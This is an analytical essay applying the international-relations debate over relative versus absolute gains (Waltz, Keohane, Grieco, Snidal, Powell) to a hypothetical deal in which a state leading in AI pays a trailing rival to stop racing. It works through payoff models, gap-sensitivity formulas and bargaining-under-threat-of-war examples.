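# Relative gains between states and the sharing of AI wealth

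## The question and the theory behind it

The relative-gains problem in international relations is that a government may turn down a deal that would benefit its own country because a rival would gain more. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars debated how often governments do this, mostly with trade and arms agreements in mind. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because the winner of a race to build the most capable systems might try to pay the other competitors to accept the result.

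Suppose one country, the leading state, is ahead in frontier AI, and a rival, the trailing state, is spending heavily to catch up. The leading state proposes a bargain. If the trailing state stops racing, it will receive a share of the wealth that AI produces, every year, enough to make its citizens much richer than they would otherwise be. The leading state keeps control of its AI systems and whatever military advantage they bring. That advantage might amount to military dominance, meaning a lead large enough that the leading state could impose its terms by force or threat at acceptable cost. Would the trailing state say yes? (A wealth transfer of this kind, in money or goods and with no share in control, is only the simplest form of AI benefit-sharing; other proposals would hand over access to the systems, or computing power and know-how.)

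Suppose that without a deal, the race would leave the leading state with resources worth 150 and the trailing state with 100. With the deal, both save the cost of racing and end up with 200 and 120. The trailing state's *absolute gain*, what it gets compared with having no deal, is 20. Its *relative gain* is its absolute gain minus the other state's. The leading state gains 50, so the trailing state's relative gain is −30, and the gap between them grows from 50 to 80. A government that cares only about absolute gains would sign the deal, but one that cares about the gap would want to know what its rival could do with the extra 30.

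A single scale of "resources" hides the fact that the trailing state receives money but gives up a place in a military competition. Even if the leading state paid enough for the trailing state to come out ahead in cash, the trailing state might still end up much less able to defend itself.

### Why insecure states compare gains

The theory starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect states. It does not mean disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that anarchy has produced arms control and tariff truces as well as arms races and trade wars. But under anarchy states cannot hand over final control of their conduct to a higher body, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their word.

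Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, built a general theory on this condition in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism. Neorealists hold that anarchy and the distribution of power explain most state behavior. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces Waltz's premises to two, that states are the key actors with no higher authority over them and that their primary aim is to survive. Waltz deduces from these that states will care a great deal about their position in the balance of power.

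Waltz's book discusses cooperation in only a few pages. He argues, roughly, that no state can rely on anyone else to guarantee its survival or know what another state will want in ten years. When two states profit from cooperating, each becomes more capable, because a government can spend new income on weapons as well as on hospitals. If the profit splits two to one, the state with the larger share could use the difference to damage or destroy its partner. A state that feels insecure therefore has to ask "Who will gain more?", while a secure state could be content to ask whether both will gain. A larger profit does not solve the problem as long as each state fears how the other will use its increased strength, and at a fixed ratio it widens the difference between their gains.

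This problem can arise even if the partner isn't malicious. Waltz is explicit that the obstacle may lie outside the character and immediate intentions of both states, and that uncertainty about later intentions is enough. This makes the AI offer harder to trust, because even if the leading state has a spotless record, nobody can vouch for its future governments.

In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) distinguishes neorealism from the older realism of Hans Morgenthau, who treated power as an end in itself. Waltz sees power as a possibly useful means, and thinks a state runs risks with too much of it as well as with too little. His argument therefore doesn't require states to want power for its own sake. It doesn't require envy either. Envy can also make governments compare gains, but an envious government would resent any gain by a rival, while Waltz's insecure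 government minds only the gains that a rival could use against it. If the leading state's extra wealth could never become a threat, this argument would give no reason to refuse the deal. Much of the later debate is about whether such gains could become a threat.

The idea that safety matters more than wealth is much older than neorealism. Adam Smith generally opposed trade restrictions, but he defended England's Navigation Acts, which favoured English shipping, arguing that defence is "of much more importance than opulence".

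Waltz adds that the fear of dependence also limits cooperation. The more a state specialises, the more it relies on others for what it has stopped producing. An ever finer division of labour would make the world as a whole richer, but each state would then have to worry about securing its supplies. Small and poorly endowed states often have to accept this dependence, because self-sufficiency would cost them too much. States that can resist it usually try either to control what they depend on or to become less dependent.

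*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984), a book on the other side of the debate, gives a good example. It describes how the United States, during the Second World War and just after it, controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and gained more control over Middle Eastern oil. Both measures made Britain more dependent on American goodwill, and so made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the postwar economy. Keohane adds that, from a liberal economic standpoint, the monetary and trade arrangements that followed made everyone better off. Even so, some of the British who agreed to the terms saw them as a necessary sacrifice. A trailing state living partly on AI transfers would be open to the same kind of pressure, even if the transfers narrowed the gap in wealth.

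### The firm that sells part of its market

Waltz supports the argument with a comparison from economics that fits the AI offer better than most later writing on relative gains. The comparison comes from William Fellner, the economist who wrote *Competition Among the Few* (1949), a book about oligopoly, meaning markets with only a few sellers.

When two firms compete for the same customers, competition holds down both firms' profits. Their combined profit would be highest if they acted as a single company, which might well require one of them to withdraw from part of the market. The firm that stays could then pay the other more than it used to earn from the customers it gave up. Both would make more money than before, so on a plain reading of self-interest both should agree.

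Waltz, following Fellner, thinks the firm that is asked to withdraw should resist if it can, because the pact may not last. The relative strength of firms shifts unpredictably, and a firm that has grown stronger may decide that it no longer needs to pay. If a price war then breaks out, the firm that accepted a smaller market in return for larger profits is at a grave disadvantage. Fellner uses military terms, saying that a firm should not disarm in relation to its rivals because warfare between them can always start again. Waltz thinks firms still care about profit, but they have to survive to earn it, so they compromise between making the most money and running the least risk of going under.

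Waltz's example of a firm that withdraws in return for compensation raises nearly the same question as whether a trailing state would accept AI transfers. Waltz was writing about international politics in general in 1979, and the resemblance is accidental, but the structure is the same. One side is compensated in one area for retreating in another, and open rivalry may then return.

The comparison is imperfect, but not all of its flaws count against the deal. As Waltz acknowledges, governments protect firms from physical attack. A firm that misjudges the deal goes bankrupt, whereas a state that misjudges it may lose its independence, so the state has more reason for caution. But a firm can save its compensation and later use it to re-enter the market. If money could get a state back into the AI race just as quickly, accepting the transfer would be much less dangerous than Waltz's reasoning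 implies. Fellner's firm also has real customers to sell, while a trailing state that was going to lose the race anyway has less to give up. That state should compare the deal with the position it would hold after losing, which may be much worse than its position today.

### Cheating and repeated dealings

Neoliberal institutionalists, the neorealists' main opponents in this debate, hold that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy through repeated interaction, information and institutions. Keohane adopts the realists' premise that states are rational and egoistic in order to show that the realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow from it.

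Keohane also distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each side's selfish policy happens to suit the other, so neither needs to adjust. Cooperation begins with conflicting policies, which governments change through bargaining or some other mutual adjustment. The resulting bargains can benefit all parties, "though not necessarily equally", as Keohane remarks in passing.

On this account the main obstacle is cheating. The standard model is the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Keohane's version, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). So both defect and get 2, although both could have had 3. In the same way, two states that would each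 be better off with a pause in an arms race can fail to get one because each is tempted to cheat, even if they have no deeper conflict of interest.

The result changes if the players expect to meet again and again. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who studied the repeated game, found that a simple strategy called tit for tat does well in a wide range of settings. The player cooperates on the first move and after that copies whatever the other player did last. Keohane's numbers make it easy to see when this is enough to deter cheating. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, the two courses are worth:

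- cooperating every year: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- defecting from now on: 4 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

A state does at least as well by cooperating as by cheating whenever *d* is one half or more, meaning that it cares about next year at least half as much as this year. It then has no reason to cheat, even without a world government to enforce cooperation.

Axelrod and Keohane developed this point in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). They argued that the prospect of future dealings encourages states to cooperate now when they have long time horizons, when the stakes stay regular from one round to the next, and when each state gets quick, reliable information about what the others are doing. International institutions help with several of these conditions by setting standards that make violations recognisable and by gathering information. Some can also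 exclude cheats from the benefits. Keohane's examples include the International Energy Agency, whose emergency sharing scheme gives only members a right to oil. Cooperation is also easier among a few governments, because they can watch one another far more closely than a large group can.

A neoliberal asked to design the AI bargain would presumably use these tools. The leading state would pay in yearly instalments instead of a lump sum. Inspectors would check that the trailing state had stopped its AI programme, and that state could restart the programme if the payments stopped. The right to restart looks like the weakest part of the design. Keohane observes that governments can usually reverse a decision to cooperate when a partner reneges, and that this reduces the temptation to cheat much as repetition does. But a state that has let its AI programme lapse for five years may have very little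 to go back to.

### Unequal gains from a kept agreement

Even if all of this worked, it would not answer Waltz. In Keohane's game, both players get 3 when they cooperate, so one falls behind only if the other cheats. These equal payoffs assume away the realist worry that one state could gain more than another from an agreement both keep. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, says simple set-ups like this show that cooperation is useful in the long run but give liberals no way to dismiss the worry about relative gains.

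Keohane acknowledges in *After Hegemony* that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may therefore resist even mutually beneficial cooperation if it helps others more. But the book quickly moves on to the obstacles that remain when no government has such motives, and its formal argument assumes that each state cares only about its own welfare.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, made this worry the centre of a realist reply to neoliberalism and expressed it as a formula in which a state subtracts something from its own payoff when a rival gains more. By anarchy, realists meant that nobody can stop a partner from breaking a promise, and also that nobody can protect a state from a partner that keeps every promise and grows stronger by doing so. Grieco argued that neoliberals had recognised only the first meaning,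 and that their theory therefore attends exclusively to cheating and cannot account for relative gains at all.

The realist claim is worded fairly modestly, and it doesn't settle how much relative gains matter in practice. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange between Grieco and two critics, presents the realist claim that fear of others' greater benefits "frequently" impedes cooperation, which leaves plenty of room to argue about when it does.

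Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, inspection is perfect, the trailing state stops racing and the leading state pays in full every year. The trailing state is richer by 20, but the gap between the two states has grown from 50 to 80, and good enforcement makes that outcome more certain. A trailing state that fears what its rival could do with a lead of 80 may refuse to sign, even if it is sure that both sides would keep the agreement.

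## How concern about falling behind changes which deals a state accepts

Grieco's formula for such a refusal starts from a particular picture of what states want. He calls them "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care less about pulling ahead of others than about losing ground to them. As Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes the central claim, a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if it expects its partners to gain relatively more. Grieco writes the value of a deal to such a state as

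U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its gap sensitivity, the weight it puts on a rival's larger gain. Lieshout adds the natural decision rule: having no deal counts as zero, so the state signs if U is above zero and refuses if U is below it. If k is zero, only V remains, which is how neoliberals usually describe a state's interests. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco notes that Arthur Stein, one of the scholars he criticises, openly called this "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest".

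In the earlier AI example, with gains of 20 and 50, the deal is worth 20 − 30k to the trailing state, so it signs if k is below two thirds. If k is 1, the deal is worth −10 and the trailing state refuses. The leading state could change that by handing over just 3.4 of its 50.

Lieshout, who accepts the realist premises but thinks Grieco too pessimistic, noticed that the formula is more lenient than the claim it is supposed to express. Suppose a state would gain 25 and its partner 60. According to the claim, the state should refuse because its partner gains more. But if k, the weight the state gives to the gap, is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state signs. If the partner gained only 26, the state would refuse only if k exceeded 25. Lieshout counts this leniency against the formula, but it seems to me a reason to prefer the formula to the claim, since few governments would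 give up a large benefit over a trivial gap.

 In a book two years later, Grieco himself softened the claim, and now expected a refusal only where gaps would "substantially favor partners".

Under the formula, a state also benefits from gaps in its own favour. Suppose the state would lose 5 from a deal and its rival would lose 20. With k at 1, the deal is worth −5 + 15 = 10 to the state, so it would make itself poorer to hurt its rival more, which is odd for a defensive state. Grieco said that unfavourable gaps matter more than favourable ones, but a single k gives both the same weight.

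### What makes a state more sensitive to gaps

Grieco thinks k varies from one pair of states to another. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of unsigned study notes on his book, k is lower among long-term allies who face a common enemy. It is higher for a state in relative decline and when a partner could easily turn its gains into military capability. In 1988 he held that k stays above zero even between allies, but the book makes an exception for allies who face "clear, immediate threats".

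Judged by this list, an AI deal between rivals looks like a hard case. The trailing state is by definition falling behind, and it has to worry about the military uses of whatever the leading state builds. An ally of the leading state might worry much less about the same deal.

Lieshout adds that concern about gaps depends on the existing difference in power. When one state is far stronger than another, the weaker one avoids conflict and the stronger one has little to fear from the weaker one's growth, so both worry less about gaps. As their power becomes more equal, either may see any increase in the other's strength as a threat, especially if neither can predict what the other will do. This reasoning suggests that a state close behind the leader would be the hardest to buy off.

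Lieshout's argument fits states that have already settled into unequal positions. A trailing state deciding whether to sign a deal is still near parity, and would lose that position by signing. The argument therefore does not show that the state would worry less about falling behind once the deal had made it much weaker.

Lieshout also expects k to fall once an arrangement is well established. A state that has specialised to suit the arrangement has more to lose by leaving, so it thinks more about its own payoff and less about its partner's. Waltz would treat the same dependence as a reason not to sign. Both could be right, because a government may fear that its successors will be too dependent on the arrangement to refuse it.

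The formula offers no way to measure k except from the decisions it is meant to explain. If a state turns down 25 because its partner would get 60, k must be above 0.71, but the government may instead have refused because it distrusted its partner or expected a better offer. Robert Powell, another participant in the debate, objected to building the concern into a state's preferences at all, since the concern depends on the dangers the state faces.

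### The amended prisoner's dilemma

Sensitivity to gaps in payoffs makes cheating more tempting, even when a kept agreement would benefit both sides equally. Adding Grieco's term for this sensitivity to Keohane's prisoner's dilemma does not change the payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, because neither outcome has a gap. But if only one state cheats, its payoff rises from 4 to 4 + 3k and its victim's falls from 1 to 1 − 3k, where k is how sensitive each state is to gaps.

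Cooperating with a partner who plays tit for tat is now worthwhile only if a state puts a weight of at least (1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k) on next year's payoff. This minimum is one half when k is zero, as before, and rises to four fifths when k is 1. Repeated dealings can still support cooperation, but governments have to be more patient than they did when k was zero.

Unequal gains cause a different problem. Suppose the leading state gets 5 when both states cooperate and 6 when it alone cheats, while the trailing state's payoffs stay the same. The table illustrates how the trailing state would value each outcome.

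| Outcome | Trailing state's gain | Leading state's gain | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 0.25 | Value if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trailing state cheats | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.75 | 7 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the leading state cheats | 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.25 | −4 |

The trailing state prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection when k is below one half, and the reverse when k is above one half. Grieco calls the latter case "Amended Deadlock", according to the study notes on Knowt. Inspectors and repeated dealings cannot secure an agreement in that case, because they only help states obtain a bargain that both want.

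A different division of the gains could make cooperation worthwhile for the trailing state. If the leading state gave it half a point, leaving them with 4.5 and 3.5, mutual cooperation would be worth 2.5 to the trailing state even with k at 1, more than the 2 it gets from mutual defection. Grieco's book recognises such side-payments and gives the example of subsidies to Ireland and Italy for joining a European monetary system led by the German mark.

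The political scientist Duncan Snidal agreed that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two states. But in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), he argued that they matter much less if the absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma.

 

Suppose two governments both think an arms race so dangerous that each would rather keep a joint pause than cheat on it. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If each state also gives the gap between their payoffs a weight of k, cheating alone is worth 3 + 2k. The pause remains the best outcome for both until k exceeds one half, when the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. It never becomes a deadlock, because a joint pause benefits both equally and so both still prefer it to an arms race, however large k is.

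### How large a share would be enough

Suppose a deal creates a joint gain of 100, which the two states can divide as they like. If the trailing state receives s, the leading state keeps 100 − s, and the deal is worth s − k(100 − 2s) to the trailing state. It accepts if its share of the joint gain exceeds k/(1 + 2k). As an illustration:

| Gap sensitivity (k) | Smallest acceptable payment out of 100 |
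|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 48 |

The trailing state never needs more than 50 to accept a deal, because an equal split gives it a gain of 50 and leaves no gap in gains for it to resent.

The same arithmetic applies if the leading state is also sensitive to gaps. If k is 2 for both states, each insists on at least 40, and any payment between 40 and 60 satisfies both. Greater sensitivity narrows this range, but in this model some payment always satisfies both states. That is surprisingly hopeful, because Grieco devised the formula to explain why cooperation fails.

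Splitting the joint gain equally leaves the gap between the states unchanged. In the earlier example, the race would have left them with 150 and 100, and the deal created a joint gain of 70. Dividing that gain equally gives them 185 and 135, so the leading state is still ahead by 50. Grieco's formula counts only the change in the gap, which is zero here.

A government might reasonably compare ratios instead. The leading state begins with one and a half times the trailing state's resources, and the ratio would stay the same if the leading state received 42 of the joint gain and the trailing state received 28, or 40%. Their totals would then be 192 and 128, and the difference between them would grow from 50 to 64. Whether the trailing state has fallen behind therefore depends on the measure, and Grieco's book suggests research into how states agree on a common measure of gains.

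Whether a state accepts a deal also depends on what would happen without one. Lieshout's main complaint is that Grieco neglects this. He points out that a state may loathe that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, but join anyway because the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy.

Suppose the trailing state expects to lose the AI race and end up with 90 against the leading state's 190. The same deal, which gives the leading state 200 and the trailing state 120, would then gain the trailing state 30 and the leading state 10. Because the deal also narrows the gap by 20, its value to the trailing state is 30 + 20k, so a trailing state that cares more about gaps has *more* reason to sign. A government that still hopes to win would judge the same offer very differently, and governments in a race may well disagree about who is winning.

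### When money cannot replace power

These calculations put wealth and military power on a single scale, so a payment from the leading state to the trailing one counts as narrowing the gap that worries them. This is reasonable if the trailing state can spend the money on defences that offset its rival's lead. If it cannot, the payment narrows the gap in wealth but not the gap in military power.

To illustrate the difference, let V and W count only money, and let L be the security the trailing state loses through the deal, priced at what it would pay to avoid the loss. The deal is now worth V − k(W − V) − L. With k at 1 and a joint gain of 100, the trailing state needs a payment of (100 + L)/3:

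- If L is 50, it needs 50.
- If L is 100, it needs 67.
- If L is 200, it needs the whole 100, and the leading state has no gain left.

Above 200, no division of the joint gain is enough. The ceiling of 50 also no longer applies. Snidal, quoted by Lieshout, suggests that a larger state may overcome a smaller one's reluctance by offering it "more than an equal share of the benefits". Such an offer might work if the loss of security is moderate.

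Even this version assumes that money can compensate for the loss. If the deal gave the leading state military dominance, the trailing state might lose the ability to refuse any later demand, including a demand to return the money. Some governments would not accept any sum for that. Lieshout himself expects each additional unit of a good to be worth less to a state than the one before, but the formula gives the hundredth billion the same value as the first. It therefore probably exaggerates what very large payments can achieve.

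Miller separates the terms of a deal from the benefits of reaching one, a distinction that fits the AI offer. He argues that when states bargain over something worth fighting for, a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other, and any benefits that follow from agreement are a "dividend". His example is the 1993 China-India border agreement, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed. He counts this as a relative loss for India, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

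The example is debatable because Miller measures India's loss against everything India wanted. Lieshout would compare the agreement with what India could have had without it, and by that measure India may have lost little. The distinction is still useful for the AI offer, in which the wealth transfer is a dividend that could enrich both states, but any improvement in the leading state's military position worsens the trailing state's. Miller also observes that a prisoner's dilemma stops being one when one player can eliminate the other, because there may be no next round.

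Money that the trailing state could freely spend on its armed forces would be the best substitute for the power it gives up. But a leading state that worries about the gap between the two states would not want to finance a rival's army, and would probably try to restrict how the trailing state spent the transfer. These restrictions would make the money a poorer substitute for power, so the trailing state would ask for more money.

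### More than two states

The discussion so far has assumed only two states. Snidal's best-known result is that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. A state that signs a deal with one partner may fall behind that partner, but it also moves ahead of every state that gets nothing.

A simple calculation illustrates the idea, though it is not Snidal's own model. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others, and only its partner gains anything else from the deal. With k at 1, the state accepts if it gets at least this fraction of its partner's gain:

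| Number of states | Fraction of the partner's gain it needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/10 |

Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus the amount by which that gain falls short of the other states' average. If the state gains 30 and its only partner gains 100, the deal is worth 30 − 70 = −40 when there are no other states, so the state refuses. If there is a third state that gains nothing, the average gain of the others falls to 50, and the deal is worth 30 − 20 = 10. Snidal concluded that relative gains "cannot prop up the realist critique" of theories of cooperation. He allowed that they may affect which states cooperate with each other when a few states are central.

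This illustration depends heavily on the averaging, and a realist has good reason to object to it because states single out particular rivals. A government that fears one neighbour takes little comfort from moving ahead of a dozen distant countries. In the 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid confronting the realist arguments. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that his central result does not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

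Even if the result holds generally, the size of the effect depends on how much attention a government gives its partner, because extra states help only as far as they draw attention away from that partner. Suppose there are six states, k is 1, and a state can give the others unequal weight. It then needs a fraction of its partner's gain equal to half the weight it gives that partner. If it divides its attention equally among the other five, it needs one tenth. If it gives its partner 80% of its attention, it needs two fifths, close to the half it would need if the two were alone.

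Another objection, from a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, is that Snidal's model covers only two cooperating states and gives the wrong answer for public goods with many contributors. The evidence is weak because it comes from the applicant's own master's dissertation. But the distinction between two-state cooperation and public goods matters for AI, because some benefits of an agreement, such as a lower risk of accidents, would reach states that had not signed it.

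### A close rival and a middle power

Suppose the United States leads in AI and offers China a wealth transfer to stop racing. China would give the United States more weight than any of the nearly two hundred other states, because its position against Brazil or Norway would have little bearing on whether it could resist American pressure. The two-state calculation is therefore the better guide, and Snidal's allowance for a few central states can cover this case. The same reasoning would apply to the United States if China led.

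Snidal also thought it plausible that concern about relative gains peaks when two states are roughly equal and drops when one is far ahead. To keep his formal analysis simple, he instead assumed that the smaller state in any pair is always more concerned. The weakest states would then be the hardest to satisfy, whereas the first view implies that a close second would be hard to satisfy. Which assumption is used matters little for China but a good deal for a middle power.

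Suppose a middle power has no realistic chance of winning the race, and the leading state offers the same deal to it and to four of its neighbours. Each deal gives the recipient 10 and the leading state 20. To illustrate Snidal's point, let k be 1 and let each country compare itself with the average of the other five.

If the four neighbours accept and the middle power refuses, the others gain 24 on average and it gains nothing, an outcome worth −24 to it. If it accepts as well, it gains 10 and the others gain 28 on average, which is worth −8, so it accepts. It would accept any gain above 2, because most of the gap it fears would open up whether or not it signed.

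Both of those values are negative. All five countries would prefer that none of them signed, which is worth zero to each, but each does better by signing regardless of what the others do. The offer has put them in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the leading state. The five countries might do better by bargaining as a group, if they could trust each other not to make separate deals.

The pressure to accept a deal can be stronger when a state is concerned about one particular rival. Suppose a middle power cares only about one neighbour, and that neighbour has accepted 10. An offer of just 4 is then worth −2 to the middle power, while refusing is worth −10. It will therefore accept, though it would block both deals if it could. A middle power that mainly fears the leading state is back in the two-state case and needs half of what the leading state gains from their deal.

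The fear of missing out also depends on the leading state being able to withhold the benefits from countries that refuse. It can easily withhold a cash payment, but it has more trouble withholding cheaper goods or new medicines that spread through ordinary trade. A country that expects to get those anyway has less reason to sign.

A leading state might therefore win over many middle powers with small payments but not its closest rival. Those deals might even make the rival harder to persuade, because each one would add to the leading state's gains and leave the rival further behind, and on Grieco's account a state in relative decline becomes more sensitive to gaps. With a joint gain of 100, if that sensitivity, k, rose from 1 to 2, the smallest payment the rival accepts would rise from 33 to 40, not counting any compensation for its lost security.

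## When a rival's larger gain becomes a danger

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, backed his objection to Grieco's formula with a model in which states want only absolute gains. These states may still refuse a deal that benefits them, because the other side's larger gain now can leave them worse off later.

Miller explains the approach by comparing states to firms. Economists expect a monopolist to behave differently from a firm with many competitors, but they assume that both want to maximize profit and attribute the difference to the market each operates in. Powell likewise keeps the states' aims fixed and varies what they can do to each other.

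In his model, two states first choose whether to cooperate, and their gains affect how strong they are later. Either state can then use force, with a better chance of winning if it gained more in the first round. If neither attacks, they continue dealing with each other.

A state deciding whether to cooperate has to consider first what its rival could later do by force. If states would lose little by fighting, a rival that has gained more can profit by attacking. The state that would fall behind foresees this and rejects the deal, even though the deal would make it richer in the short run. If states would lose so much by fighting that none would start a war, the rival can't use its larger gain to do harm, and the state that would fall behind accepts the deal.

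The first case matches what neorealists predict and the second what neoliberals predict. Powell presents many of the differences between the two theories as special cases of his model. Both cases occur under anarchy. Miller complains that realists often use anarchy, which is always present, to explain failures to cooperate that happen only some of the time. The cost of using force, unlike anarchy, varies between periods and between pairs of states.

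### The price of military weakness

The same reasoning can be used to measure the harm of falling behind. The example below leaves out most of Powell's game. It takes its treatment of war from *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996), in which the winner takes everything in dispute and each side suffers losses from fighting.

Suppose two states divide a stake worth 100, perhaps influence over a contested region, and each holds 50. They have equal chances of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to either state. Since both already have 50, neither can credibly threaten to attack.

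Now suppose they sign a deal that raises the leading state's chance of winning a war to 0.8. War is now worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the leading state, so it will not settle for less than 70, which is 20 more than it has. War is worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to the trailing state, which would give up as much as 40 of its 50 to avoid fighting. The trailing state therefore loses between 20 and 40, depending on how well each side bargains.

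The cost of war changes this range in a slightly surprising way:

| Cost of war to each side | Value of war to the leading state | Value of war to the trailing state | What the trailing state concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 15 | 25 to 35 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 20 to 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 10 to 50 |
| 40 | 40 | −20 | Nothing |

When war costs 40, the leading state would get less by fighting than the 50 it already holds. It has no credible threat, and its military advantage does the trailing state no harm. But the danger doesn't fade steadily as war becomes more expensive. A costlier war makes the leading state less eager to fight, and it also makes the trailing state more anxious to avoid fighting. In the first three rows these effects cancel out, so that the middle of the range stays at 30. The threat disappears only when the cost reaches 30. (In practice, a government might well doubt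 a threat to start a war for a very small profit.)

Small military advantages are harmless for a similar reason. If war costs 10, the leading state does better by fighting than by keeping its 50 only if its chance of winning exceeds 0.6. Powell found the same in his fuller model, in which two states make each other offers and can attack instead of answering. When the existing division of benefits is close to what a war would produce, the gains from fighting don't cover its cost and the probability of war is zero.

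The trailing state can lose without a fight. In Powell's model, bargaining never breaks down as long as each state knows what the other would accept, and the weaker side gives way. If the states are unsure of each other's willingness to fight, a larger mismatch between power and benefits generally makes war more likely. A weaker state is readier to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. A trailing state that signs the deal may therefore face some risk of war as well as the concessions.

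The deal is worthwhile only if the payment exceeds the concession that the trailing state expects to make later. If either side is equally likely to dictate the terms, the expected concession is 30. A payment of 25 would be too small, even though it exceeds the 20 that the leading state is certain to demand.

A smaller payment would be enough if the trailing state were going to lose ground even without a deal. If the leading state's chance of winning would reach 0.7 anyway, signing would add only 10 to the expected concession.

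#### When the payment can also be taken

So far, the leading state could not take back what it paid. Suppose instead that the payment goes into a reserve fund that the winner of a war would also seize. A payment of T raises the stake to 100 + T, so war is worth 0.8 × (100 + T) − 10 to the leading state. The leading state will demand at least that much, which leaves the trailing state with at most 30 + 0.2T. The trailing state therefore needs a payment of at least 100 to get back to the 50 it started with. If the winner could not seize the fund, the minimum payment would be 20.

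If the leading state had complete military dominance and was certain to win, it could demand at least 90 + T. The trailing state would keep at most 10, however large the payment, because the leading state could take each extra unit paid. Real transfers would probably do somewhat better than this, because wealth the trailing state has already spent on its citizens' health or education is harder to seize than foreign reserves. Still, promising more money would do little to reassure a government that doubts it could keep what it already has.

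### What gap sensitivity measures

The example also suggests where Grieco's k might come from. Suppose the leading state's chance of winning a war rises by one percentage point for each unit by which its gain exceeds the trailing state's. A gap of 30 then raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, and the trailing state expects to concede 30. A gap of 20 raises it to 0.7, and the trailing state expects to concede 20. A government with no interest in relative gains for their own sake would therefore behave as though it had a k of 1.

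The value of k depends on the situation, even when the government's aims stay the same. If war costs each side 10, a gap of up to 10 gives the leading state no credible threat, so k is zero for gaps of that size. If war costs each side 40, k is also zero for a gap of 30.

In *Anarchy in international relations theory*, a review of the wider debate, Powell (1994) suggests that Grieco's formula could serve as a "reduced form", a shorthand that summarises the result of a fuller model without showing how the result comes about. He doubts that Grieco sees it that way, because Grieco seems to hold that any description of a state's interests must include a separate term for relative gains. On Powell's view, as Miller puts it, the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. He argues that how much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, including whether attack is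 easier than defence.

This makes it risky to apply the earlier calculations, which used a fixed k, to an AI deal. A k estimated from trade negotiations between two nuclear powers might be close to zero because neither could profit from war. That estimate would be a poor guide to a deal that changed which of them could win a war.

### Conditions that may change

Keohane could accept most of Powell's argument. In a 1993 essay on institutional theory after the Cold War, he replied to Grieco that relative gains matter when a partner could use its advantage against the state that fell behind. Otherwise, he thought, states can concentrate on their own gains. Two years later he and Lisa Martin, another institutionalist, went further and wrote that their theory "shows under what conditions realist propositions are valid".

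Miller quotes this passage, finds it unhelpful, and asks how it differs from anything a realist would say. This complaint about the passage is fair, since it is hard to disagree with a claim that something matters under some conditions. Powell's work gives the claim more content, because a government can at least try to estimate the cost of using force and the effect of gains on military strength.

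Grieco answers that a government cannot know when the conditions will change, which is much like Waltz's point about future intentions. A state might reasonably believe that any country would lose too much by starting a war today, but have no idea whether that will hold in twenty years. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco says that Powell's model is constructive but leaves out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

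This is a good reason for even states at peace to have some concern about relative gains, but it doesn't show how much they should have. Suppose war would cost each side 40 today, and there is a one in ten chance that the cost will fall to 10 while the deal is in force. The trailing state would expect to concede 30 if that happened, so its expected loss is 3. It should still sign a deal that makes it richer by 5. If the chance were one in four, the expected loss would be 7.5 and it should refuse. The uncertainty Grieco describes means that governments have to estimate the danger, and two well-informed governments could reach very different estimates.

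The expected loss may also understate the problem. A government might refuse a one in ten chance of losing its independence even if the expected loss seemed small compared with the payment. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) allows that states might in principle prefer no agreement to any division of the expected gains if they are very averse to risk and unsure how an agreement will change their relative positions.

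Keohane's reassurance depends on the stronger side still suffering heavy losses from war, but the lead that an AI deal protects might itself reduce those losses. If the leading state's losses from war fell from 40 to 10 while the trailing state's stayed at 40, war would again be worth 70 to the leading state and −20 to the trailing state, which would give up its whole 50 to avoid it.

### Building up arms in response

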